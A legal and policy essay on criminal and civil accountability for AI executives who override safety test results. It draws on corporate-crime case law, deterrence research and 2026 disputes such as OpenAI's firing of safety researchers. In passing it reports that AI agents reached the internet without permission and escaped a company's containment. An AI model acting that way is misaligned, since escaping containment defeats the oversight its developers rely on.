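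Under *Park*, prosecutors must show that an officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation, and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent it is not guilty. Three justices dissented because they thought the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if it found him responsible.

If Congress applied this doctrine to safety frameworks, R and the chief executive of the divided company could both be guilty, because each could have asked for the result and stopped the release. The head of testing would be guilty only if that job included the power to stop the release. An early warning could serve the same purpose as the 1970 letter. If an OpenAI executive had heard in the spring of 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission, that executive could hardly have claimed in July to trust the company's containment.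 No published account shows that a senior executive had heard this.

R cannot be convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine today, because SB 53 creates no crime. Penalties under the doctrine are also usually small. For example, Park paid $50 on each of five counts.

Prison is possible, however. Judge Murphy (2016), in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster*, upheld three-month sentences for Jack DeCoster, who owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. About 56,000 people fell ill in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs. Tests of the company's hens and barns had found salmonella since 2006, but apart from one test in 2009, the company did not test its eggs or keep them off the market until a new federal rule took effect in July 2010. Prosecutors had found nobody at the company who knew that the eggs it was selling were contaminated.

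The three appeal judges disagreed about whether this was enough for prison, and why. Murphy held that the offense did not require knowledge, partly because the maximum sentence was only a year. Judge Gruender agreed to uphold the sentences because he thought *Park* requires negligence and the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Beam would have ruled out prison for people who did not know about the contamination. Murphy also contrasted the case with one in which another court had considered a felony sentence of up to two years too severe without proof of a guilty mind. Congress therefore probably could not combine this doctrine with a 10-year sentence like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

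Federal policy has also turned against prosecuting people who did not know they were breaking a rule. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) disfavors crimes under federal regulations that require no guilty mind, and directs prosecutors to focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful. According to the National Law Review, this may weaken enforcement under the *Park* doctrine. But the order would not shield someone like R. Under the order, agencies deciding whether to refer a case for prosecution should consider the harm risked, the defendant's potential gain and expertise, and any awareness that the conduct was illegal. R is an expert in the field who risked $100 billion in harm for $6 million, so only R's awareness of the law would be in doubt.

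### Making an executive sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 906 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 years for doing so willfully.

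Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation clinics that had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive charged under the act. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty. Five finance chiefs who had worked under Scrushy testified against him, and one of them had secretly recorded their conversations, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. But the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts in June 2005. His lawyers had argued that the finance chiefs ran the fraud and hid it from him. Being tried in Birmingham, Alabama, where he was a well-known philanthropist, probably also helped him. In 2009, a judge in a shareholder lawsuit, applying the lower civil standard of proof, ordered Scrushy to pay about $2.9 billion.

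Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but not that he knew they were false. A chief executive can read a fraudulent financial report carefully and see nothing wrong, because the fraud lies in the records behind it. A safety certificate could reveal much more if it listed every test the framework requires, the result, and the employee who ran it. In the divided company, R could not sign such a certificate without seeing the word "failed". If the head of testing had falsified the list, R would be innocent and the head of testing could be guilty.

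With the certificate alone, R could be punished only for lying, as under the perjury clause that California dropped from SB 1047. If the legislature also made it an offense to authorize the release, a truthful entry by R, such as "failed, released anyway", would be close to a confession.

### Naming the responsible person in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with what became the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent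 the breach, without having to prove that the manager knew about it.

Regulators have used these powers sparingly. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Five years later, the regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready. Because his responsibilities were in writing, he could not easily argue that someone else was responsible for checking the supplier.

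The same 2013 act created a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. It covers a senior manager of a bank who takes or agrees to a decision, or does not take steps to prevent one, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. Prosecutors must also prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected and that the decision caused the failure.

No one is known to have been prosecuted for this offense. It covers only decisions made from March 2016 onward, after the crisis that prompted it, and few British banks have failed since then. Proving that one decision caused a bank to collapse would also be difficult.

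The offense nearly fits R, who knew of a serious risk and took it. But if an AI version required an actual catastrophe, prosecutions would fail in 95% of cases like R's. A legislature could drop that condition and keep the written statement of responsibilities. A frontier developer would have to tell the regulator in advance who approves releases, and in the divided company that person would have a duty to look up the test result.

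### Blankenship and Forkner

In two well-known safety cases against individuals, prosecutors convicted Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, but failed to convict Mark Forkner, a pilot at Boeing.

Prosecutors charged Blankenship mainly with conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards in the period before the Upper Big Branch explosion, not with causing the explosion. They showed that he received daily reports of safety violations at the mine and frequent updates on its production. In a phone call that he recorded, he said an internal memo on safety problems would be a terrible document to have to hand over if a miner died. Christopher Blanchard, who ran the subsidiary operating the mine, testified under an immunity agreement that Blankenship considered it cheaper to pay fines than to follow the safety laws. But Blanchard also helped the defense by denying that he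 had conspired with Blankenship.

In December 2015, the jury convicted Blankenship on the safety charge, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of deceiving investors and regulators about Massey's safety record. The deception charges together carried up to 30 years in prison. Blankenship received the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. David Hughart, who ran another Massey subsidiary and pleaded guilty to similar conduct, received three and a half years.

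Blankenship appealed, partly over the meaning of "willfully". The appeals court held in 2017 that reckless disregard of the rules was enough under the mine safety law. Willfulness can therefore be easier to prove than the table suggests, and a legislature that wants to protect executives who honestly misread a rule should define the word.

Forkner was the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, which had a new flight-control system called MCAS that contributed to the aircraft's two crashes. Prosecutors said Forkner learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate in far more situations than regulators had been told, and hid this so that airlines would not need expensive simulator training. They charged him with defrauding the airlines. Their best evidence was a message telling a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

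The last word of that message was a serious problem for prosecutors, who had to prove that Forkner acted knowingly. The defense said that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

Prosecutors charged no senior Boeing executive. Their 2021 agreement with the company stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive during both crashes, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle civil claims that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. He did not admit wrongdoing.

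Blankenship controlled the mine and received constant information about it. Forkner had only part of the information and did not decide whether the aircraft would fly. To convict someone over an AI release, prosecutors would need a defendant who had the power to stop it and evidence as direct as the evidence against Blankenship.

### Can a company's own framework support a conviction?

The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. The law must also be precise enough to keep prosecutors from choosing their targets at will. A framework that a company wrote for itself may fail both requirements.

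Courts have been reluctant to let private rules define crimes. In 2009, a federal judge threw out the conviction of Lori Drew, who had broken MySpace's terms of service by helping to create a fake profile. The judge reasoned that treating any breach of a website's terms as a crime would give users too little warning and prosecutors too much discretion.

R has much less reason to complain. Few people read a website's terms, but R knew the company's framework and had the authority to follow it. The rule that a model must pass a particular test is also clear. Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge or willfulness makes notice easier to establish, because it excludes people who did not know they were breaking a rule.

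OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would be a poor case for prosecution, because the rule is arguably ambiguous and courts normally resolve real doubt about the scope of a crime in the defendant's favor. An executive could also argue that officials never objected. Just Security reports that prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, then dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had asked to hear from two federal drug agents who had communicated regularly with FedEx but never told it to stop. If R's company had published the failed test and no regulator had objected, R's lawyers would make the same argument.

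The government can reduce the problem by approving or writing the rule. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a person who knowingly violates a condition of a factory's discharge permit can go to prison for up to three years. A public agency sets the terms of the permit the company applies for. If Congress attached a prison sentence to the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks, the regulations should state exactly which tests a model must pass and what prosecutors must prove about the executive's state of mind. The 2025 executive order already asks agencies to do this for new regulations that carry criminal penalties.

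### Records and witnesses

To prove that R overrode the framework, prosecutors would want the version of it in force on the day of the release, the dated test result, the approval with R's name on it, and a message showing that R had read the result. A reply from R, such as "we can't wait for this", would be stronger evidence. Minutes of a safety meeting could show that someone asked for a delay and R refused.

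Some of these records might not exist. SB 53 requires a company to keep for five years whatever it redacts from its published safety documents, but not every email or chat about a release. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, would require an annual audit of whether a large developer had complied with its framework. The auditor would make a useful witness because they could not have a financial interest in the company, but an auditor who arrived months after a release could examine only what people had written down.

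Prosecutors would therefore depend heavily on employees who saw the decision and objected to it. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026 has raised doubts about how freely such people can act.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning visible to human monitors. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was also the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In September, OpenAI's security team asked all three to unlock their personal phones. According to the fullest account, a Wall Street Journal story republished as the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt,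 an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. OpenAI fired them on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Some of the researchers had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this unapproved use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

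The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

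Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. A company has good reason to protect its model designs, and may have good reason not to discuss employees in public. Neither side says the researchers saw an executive override a safety rule, but people in their position would be likely witnesses if one did. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, so that no one "has to guess where the shifting lines now are", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

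SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. The list does not include nonprofit evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes the same evidence to one may not be protected.

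Prosecutors can call a witness whom the company has fired, but the defense will suggest that the witness wants revenge. Scrushy's lawyers attacked the finance chief even though he had recorded Scrushy on tape. A warning written before the release would be harder to discredit, but employees who fear for their jobs may not write one.

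## Would the threat of prison deter an executive from overriding a safety rule?

The threat of prison would probably deter R if R expected a real chance of conviction. R stands to gain $6 million from the release, and even a few years in prison would be a far greater loss to someone in R's position. But if R put the chance of conviction at 1%, the sentence would have to be about 30 years to outweigh the gain. Research on other crimes suggests that very long sentences do little to make up for a low chance of being caught.

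The evidence comes from other industries and other crimes. Studies of corporate crime have found that punishment on its own has little effect, but few of them measure the effect of prison separately. They also cover offenses such as pollution and price-fixing, after which an offender can be sure the courts will still exist, whereas a severe enough AI disaster might leave no courts to punish anyone.

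### How large the penalty has to be

Most economic work on deterrence starts from a model by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to be better off than they would be by doing something else. Let p be the chance of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, Y the offender's income including the gain from the offense, and U the value the offender places on a given amount of money. The expected value of offending is then:

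p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A punishment deters someone who cares only about the average result in dollars when p × f is larger than the gain. The smallest penalty that would stop R is therefore R's gain of $6 million divided by the chance of conviction.

Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the earnings a prisoner loses to the value the prisoner places on freedom. A year in prison therefore usually costs a high earner more than a low earner. Suppose R would find a year in prison as bad as losing $20 million, with $10 million for lost pay and $10 million for everything else.

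| Chance of conviction | Penalty needed to outweigh $6 million | Equivalent time in prison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | 3 years |
| 5% | $120 million | 6 years |
| 1% | $600 million | 30 years |

On these figures, a 10-year sentence, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act, would be as bad for R as losing $200 million. If the act covered overrides, the threat of that sentence would deter R as long as the chance of conviction was above 3%. A one-year sentence, like Don Blankenship's, would deter R only if the chance of conviction was above 30%.

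Deterring an executive who likes taking risks would require a greater threat than the table shows, though a cautious one would need less. People who rise to the top of a young technology company may well be unusually willing to take risks.

### Why the company's own liability may not be enough

Punishing employees separately may help even when their company pays for the harm it causes and so has a reason to control them. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) explain why in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. A company can fire an employee or sue for what the employee owns, but the employee may find another job, and the harm may be far larger than anything the company can recover.

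In their example, an accident causes $500,000 in harm. An employee who takes care reduces the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which saves $15,000 on average, but taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort. If an accident happens, the company pays for the harm and withholds the employee's entire wage of about $32,000. The employee still does not take care, because reducing the risk of losing that wage by three percentage points is worth only about $970 to them.

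If the state can add a fine of $100,000, the same reduction in risk is worth about $4,000 to the employee, who therefore takes care. The company also benefits, because having fewer accidents cuts its total cost per employee from $50,000 to $38,000 or less, even after it pays a slightly higher wage to make up for the risk of the fine.

Polinsky and Shavell's company pays for all the harm and wants its employees to be careful, whereas R's company pays for little of the harm and gains $2 billion from the release. R's company could cancel the threat of a fine by raising R's pay. A 5% chance of a $120 million fine costs R $6 million on average, which the company could cover with 0.3% of its shareholders' gain. Polinsky and Shavell would let companies reimburse employees only if the company and the employee together pay for the full harm, and R and the company would not. The company could also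 try to pay R for risking prison, but that would be much harder to arrange because any written offer would be evidence of a conspiracy.

### When fines run out

Polinsky and Shavell favor prison only when the largest fine a person can pay is too small to deter them. A fine just moves money from the offender to the state, but prison costs the public money and stops the prisoner from doing productive work. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) also treat prison as a second-best option when an employee's wealth or a legal cap limits the fine.

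This argument for prison is weaker for R than for most managers. Polinsky and Shavell thought that even the top officers of most companies were unlikely to have several million dollars, but R owns shares worth $300 million, so R could pay a fine large enough to offset the $6 million gain if the chance of conviction was at least 2%.

However, almost all of R's wealth is in the company's shares. If the share price fell before the trial, a fine that looked frightening on the day of the release might be impossible to collect, but R could still go to prison.

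Polinsky and Shavell also recommend punishing only employees who fall short of a required standard, rather than everyone involved in an accident. Employees then have a strong reason to meet the standard, because doing so protects them from punishment. If they all meet it, the state never has to imprison anyone. An offense limited to knowing overrides would work this way, because R could avoid all risk of prison by obeying the rule. Polinsky and Shavell warn that mistakes by courts weaken the case for punishing employees, since people who fear a wrongful conviction may become too cautious or avoid useful work.

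### A likely punishment or a long one

The criminologist Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Real offenders do not seem to follow the simple version of Becker's model, in which a 10% chance of three years in prison deters as well as a 1% chance of 30 years.

Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment in particular:

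- In a randomized trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.
- In California, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced 25 years or more for a third. Police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people who had only one such conviction.
- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicides.
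- In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably when people turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of majority thought that their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Nagin infers that a short sentence can deter but that adding years to an already long one achieves little, and possibly nothing.

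None of these studies involved executives. R has more to lose than a young car thief, more time to think and better legal advice, so R may pay more attention to the length of a sentence. But one of Nagin's explanations for why certainty matters is that an arrest can cost people their reputation and their job, whatever sentence they receive. This applies especially to R, who has an unusually good reputation and job to lose. A law with a two-year maximum that prosecutors regularly enforced could therefore deter R more than one with a 20-year maximum that they never used.

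### How likely a conviction would be

The law professor Coffee (2022) argues that punishment can deter executives but that the most senior ones are much harder to identify and prosecute. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public opinion on corporate crime, reports that when American prosecutors agree to treat a company leniently, they also prosecute individuals in only 27% of cases.

Suppose that prosecutors learn of 40% of overrides, charge the responsible executive in 27% of those cases, and win 80% of the trials. Multiplying these rates gives R an 8.6% chance of conviction, and a prison sentence of about three and a half years would outweigh the gain. If prosecutors learned of only 5% of overrides, the chance would fall to about 1%, and the necessary sentence would rise to about 28 years. Even these estimates of R's chance of conviction may be too high, since prosecutors sometimes charge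 someone other than the person who made the decision.

However, overrides should be easier to detect than most crimes. Few companies train frontier models, and each releases only a few, so an auditor with access to the test results could check every release against the company's framework.

For a related reason, Coffee would keep companies criminally liable. A company that can earn leniency by reporting a crime and identifying those responsible has an incentive to hand over the evidence against R. But prosecutors would have to refuse leniency to companies that offered only general promises to improve.

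### What studies of corporate crime have found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), the broadest summary of the evidence, covers 106 studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect lawbreaking by companies and the people who work for them. The punishment category includes arrests, fines and the likelihood of prosecution.

In 11 studies of individuals, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.029, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.14, so the result is consistent with a modest deterrent effect, no effect or a slight increase in crime.

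Combinations of measures did better, though their effects were still small. The average correlation was 0.096 in five studies of individuals who faced several kinds of measure at once, and 0.114 in six studies of companies. Both results were statistically significant. Of the 25 average effects the review calculated, only four were both in the right direction and statistically significant. Simpson and colleagues rated the overall quality of the evidence as low. Older studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because their designs were weaker.

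Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analyzed 80 effects from 58 studies and similarly found that only combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. They also saw promise in regular inspections that include some cooperation with the industry or education about the rules. For frontier AI, this would mean auditing releases and explaining the rules, with prosecution available for executives who ignored them anyway.

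This research leaves open whether prison deters executives, because the studies combine prison with much milder punishments and executives so rarely go to prison for corporate crimes that researchers have little to measure. In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, a plan for updating the 2014 review, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) acknowledged that relatively little was known about whether criminal prosecution works better than civil lawsuits or regulation.

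A newer review does not settle the question either. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, examined 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies broke the rules occasionally, some did so repeatedly, and others never did. The researchers note that companies rarely face criminal sanctions, so these patterns mostly reflect how companies behave under civil and regulatory enforcement. They also warn that too much oversight can provoke defiance if managers find it unfair or burdensome, though R might find it harder to resent a rule that R's own company wrote.

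An oil spill may be the closest parallel to an AI accident in this literature, since it is also rare, costly and mainly harmful to outsiders. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) reports earlier research which found that US Coast Guard inspections and monitoring reduced spills, and that the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of penalties. But an inspector can see whether a tanker is in good repair, whereas an AI model may have dangerous abilities that no test has revealed.

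### What managers say they would do

Researchers can seldom watch a manager decide whether to break the law, so they describe an imaginary situation, vary its details, and ask managers how likely they would be to commit the offense. In their 2013 study, Simpson and colleagues did this with two groups of business managers and two environmental offenses. The managers were most discouraged by credible legal penalties and by the prospect that people who mattered to them at work would find out and react badly.

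Personal considerations mattered more in a smaller survey, which asked 78 businesspeople about three situations. The respondents included managers at a large consumer goods company and business students. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do Stronger Laws Prevent Corporate Crime?* reports that stronger laws can deter corporate crime, but not because executives fear the courts.

In an earlier experiment on four types of corporate crime, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson found that moral beliefs mattered most. People with strong moral objections to an offense hardly considered its costs and benefits. Threats of legal punishment and disgrace deterred people whose objections were weaker.

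These experiments are limited because the participants were not offered $6 million and may have overstated how law-abiding they would be. Most managers also have to worry about what their superiors think, while R has power over many of the people whose disapproval might otherwise matter.

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed dozens of executives convicted of corporate crimes. He concluded that few had carefully weighed the gains against the risk of punishment. Many had acted on intuition and hardly thought about their victims, who were distant and often unknown to them.

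We cannot learn from the interviews how many executives the law deters, because deterred executives never became convicts. Convicted executives also have a reason to describe their crimes as thoughtless. But if Soltes is right, a penalty works only if executives think about it while deciding. A model release is a good time to remind them, since someone usually has to approve it. The approval form could state the penalty for an override next to the space for the test results.

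Simpson concludes in a book on corporate crime that punishment alone will not make enough companies comply. She favors cooperation in most cases and would reserve punishment for managers who respond mainly to their own interests. R, who knowingly endangers other people for money, seems to be one of them. An executive who overrides a rule because they believe it is right to do so would be harder to deter.

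### When the executive thinks a rival would do worse

An executive may override a safety rule because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that each company and country racing to build advanced AI believes it would be the best steward of the resulting power.

Such a belief greatly increases the penalty needed. Suppose R would give up $50 million to keep a careless rival from getting ahead. The override is then worth $56 million to R, and with a 10% chance of conviction the penalty would have to be $560 million, or 28 years in prison. In Paternoster and Simpson's experiment, moral objections were the strongest restraint on offending. R has no such objection if R thinks the release is the right thing to do, so deterrence has to come entirely from the threat of punishment.

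But a law that applies to every company would also make R's rivals less likely to release a dangerous model, because their executives would face prison for the same decision. R would then have less reason to hurry. This helps only with rivals that the law can reach, so an American statute would do little to reassure an executive worried about a developer in China.

The belief would rarely excuse R in court. American courts generally accept necessity as a defense only if the defendant broke the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm and had no lawful alternative. R could have reported the rival to the government or asked for permission to release the model. R may also find it easy to believe something that justifies making $6 million. The threat of prison would at least give R a reason to examine that belief more carefully.

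Executives who expect AI to transform the world soon may also care less about a distant trial. Blankenship was convicted more than five years after the mine explosion. Aguirre writes that leaders of AI companies think they could build artificial general intelligence within a few years. If R thinks there is only a 50% chance that courts will still be able to punish anyone by the time of the trial, the penalty needed to deter R doubles.

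### Punishing the override before any harm

R may also think the model is much safer than the failed test suggests. If the offense requires actual harm, as manslaughter does, this optimism weakens the threat, because R doesn't expect an accident and so doesn't expect to be prosecuted. If the offense covers the override itself, R can be guilty even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Suppose prosecutors have a 50% chance of convicting R if the accident happens. If it does not, they have only a 2% chance of convicting R under an offense that covers overrides, because few people will look closely at a release that went well. The table shows how long the sentence would have to be, again assuming R considers a year in prison as bad as losing $20 million.

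| What R believes | If the offense requires harm | If the offense covers the override |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of harm | 2.5% chance of conviction, 12 years | 4.4% chance of conviction, 7 years |
| 0.5% chance of harm | 0.25% chance of conviction, 120 years | 2.2% chance of conviction, 13 years |
| 5% chance of harm so great that no courts remain | No chance of conviction, so no sentence is enough | 1.9% chance of conviction, 16 years |

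The last row shows a difficulty specific to the most extreme AI risks. If an accident killed R or destroyed the legal system, nobody could punish R for it. A penalty that applies only after such an accident would therefore not deter R, however long the sentence. The state can punish R only in the 95% of cases where the accident does not happen, so the offense has to cover those cases.

Laws often punish dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, compares AI executives who proceed without appropriate safeguards to drunk drivers, who can go to jail because they greatly increase the chance of a crash. The article calls for the same kind of liability for people who run AI companies.

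The comparison is good in principle, but decades of crash data show how alcohol affects driving, while no comparable record shows how much a failed test increases the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. A test could be badly designed or far too strict, and an executive could go to prison for overriding a rule that protected nobody. This is a reason to limit the offense to a few tests that independent experts consider important, and to give companies a quick way to challenge a test before a release.

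The law should also give R a reason to limit the damage. If R faced the maximum sentence as soon as the model was released, keeping it available wouldn't add to the sentence. The law could set a lower sentence for executives who promptly report an override and withdraw the model, and a higher one for those who leave it running or whose decision kills someone. The lower sentence would also weaken R's incentive to hide the failed test.

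The 2% chance of conviction when no accident occurs is the weakest part of this arrangement and the easiest for a government to change. If having an auditor check every release raised that chance to 20%, the sentence needed in the last row would fall from 16 years to about 19 months.

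## What does taking away the executive's gains achieve?

Taking away R's $6 million would ensure that R did not profit from the release, but the threat of losing it would do little to prevent the release. If R thinks there is a 5% chance that the authorities will find out, the threat reduces R's expected gain by $0.3 million, to $5.7 million.

Taking away the executive's gains is worthwhile because nobody has to prove a loss. Most other civil claims against the executive would recover little or nothing unless the model caused harm. American courts already take profits from disloyal employees and from people who break securities law, but an AI safety statute would have to give courts the power to do the same to executives who breach safety commitments.

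### The wrongdoer's gain or the victim's loss

An executive can lose money for a wrong in several ways, which differ mainly in how a court or company works out the amount.

| Payment | What determines the amount | Who usually receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | The victim's loss | The victim |
| Fine | The seriousness of the breach, up to a legal maximum | The state |
| Forfeiture | The property that came from a crime or helped to commit it | The state |
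| Clawback | Pay the executive received over a set period | The company |
| Disgorgement | The wrongdoer's profit | The victims or the betrayed employer, sometimes the state |

Damages depend on the victim's loss, while disgorgement depends on the defendant's gain, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explains in its account of a recent Supreme Court case. Just after the release, R would owe at most about $1 million in damages, the amount of the company's fine. Disgorgement would take $6 million from R, whether or not an accident ever happened.

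If the accident did happen, disgorgement would be no substitute for damages. R's gain would cover 0.006% of the $100 billion in harm.

### The CIA officer's book

The case of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, clearly illustrates the fiduciary rule behind disgorgement. When he joined the agency in 1968, he agreed to let it review anything he wrote about its work before publication. He later misled officials into thinking he would submit his book about CIA activities in South Vietnam, then published it without doing so. He had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued.

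In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that all of Snepp's profits from his book belonged to the government, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The majority reasoned that the damage done by such a book could not be quantified, that a token award would deter nobody, and that the government might have to reveal secrets in court to win punitive damages. It called taking the profits "swift and sure", and considered it fair to Snepp because it reached only the money he had made from the breach.

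Like Snepp, who was at fault for skipping the review even if his book gave away no secrets, R is at fault for overriding the test even if the model turns out to be harmless. A court could therefore take R's gain without hearing evidence on, for example, exactly how the model might help someone build a weapon.

But Snepp owed his duty to the CIA, the party that sued. R owes the equivalent duty to the company, which could decide not to claim the profit, as with any other fiduciary claim. Three justices also dissented in Snepp's case, arguing that no statute, contract or common-law rule authorized the government to take profits from a book that contained no secrets. A legislature could avoid both problems by writing the remedy into a statute and giving the claim to a public authority.

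### From *Kokesh* to *Sripetch*

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has won disgorgement orders since the 1970s. The Supreme Court has considered this power three times since 2017, at first mostly limiting it.

In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held unanimously that disgorgement "operates as a penalty" under the relevant time limit, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kokesh v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, so the SEC had to bring its claim within five years. Congress has since allowed ten years for violations that require proof of a guilty state of mind.

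In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement is equitable relief if it does not exceed the wrongdoer's profits after legitimate expenses and is "awarded for victims". Equitable remedies historically aimed to undo a wrong without punishing the wrongdoer. Congress responded to the ruling with a statute, in force since 2021, that expressly lets the SEC seek disgorgement of any unjust enrichment a person received "as a result of" a violation.

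Appeals courts then disagreed about whether investors who had lost no money could be victims. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in the case of Ongkaruck Sripetch, whose schemes involved at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. He and his associates acquired shares, had promoters talk them up without revealing who was paying, and sold after the price rose. A trial court ordered him to give up about $2.5 million plus more than $1 million in interest, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on executives' liability. Sripetch objected that the SEC had not shown that any investor lost money.

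The Court ruled unanimously against Sripetch on June 4, 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote that traditional equitable principles "do not require a showing of pecuniary loss", as Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) report in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*. The defendant need only have profited by interfering with someone's legally protected interests. Equitable principles favor taking such a profit over letting the wrongdoer keep it. A defendant can face both disgorgement and prison. Sripetch also received a 21-month sentence after pleading guilty to selling unregistered securities, according to Newsday (2026).

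The ruling is narrow. Sripetch had conceded that his schemes violated investors' protected interests, so the Court did not have to define those interests. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues infer in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* (2026) that disgorgement may still be unavailable for technical violations that do not invade those interests. The Court also did not decide whether the SEC may keep the money when it cannot practically distribute it to investors. The question matters because the SEC won orders for $6.1 billion in 2024 and returned only $345 million to victims that year, according to Morgan Lewis' *A Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers* (2026). Part of the gap exists because distributing money to investors often takes years.

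It is also unclear whether defendants can demand a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees one in federal civil cases that seek legal remedies, such as damages, but not in those that seek only equitable ones. The Court assumed without deciding that disgorgement is still equitable. Justice Thomas argued in a separate opinion that Congress made it a legal remedy in the 2021 statute. Appeals courts have already split on the question, as Baker and Erroll (2026) note in *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms*. Gorsuch warned that using the statute to obtain penalties "would invite other questions too", according to Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* (2026). He cited a 2024 decision that gives defendants a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud.

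### What an AI safety statute would have to add

*Kokesh*, *Liu* and *Sripetch* are all securities cases. The SEC could seek R's profit today if R lied to investors about the failed test and sold shares at the inflated price, but not if R told them the truth. The penalty clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide for fines on the company and do not mention an executive's profits. California's attorney general has been able to seek disgorgement under the state's unfair-competition law since 2024, but no court is known to have ordered it under that law against an executive who overrode a safety framework. A legislature that wants courts to take R's gain should say so in the statute.
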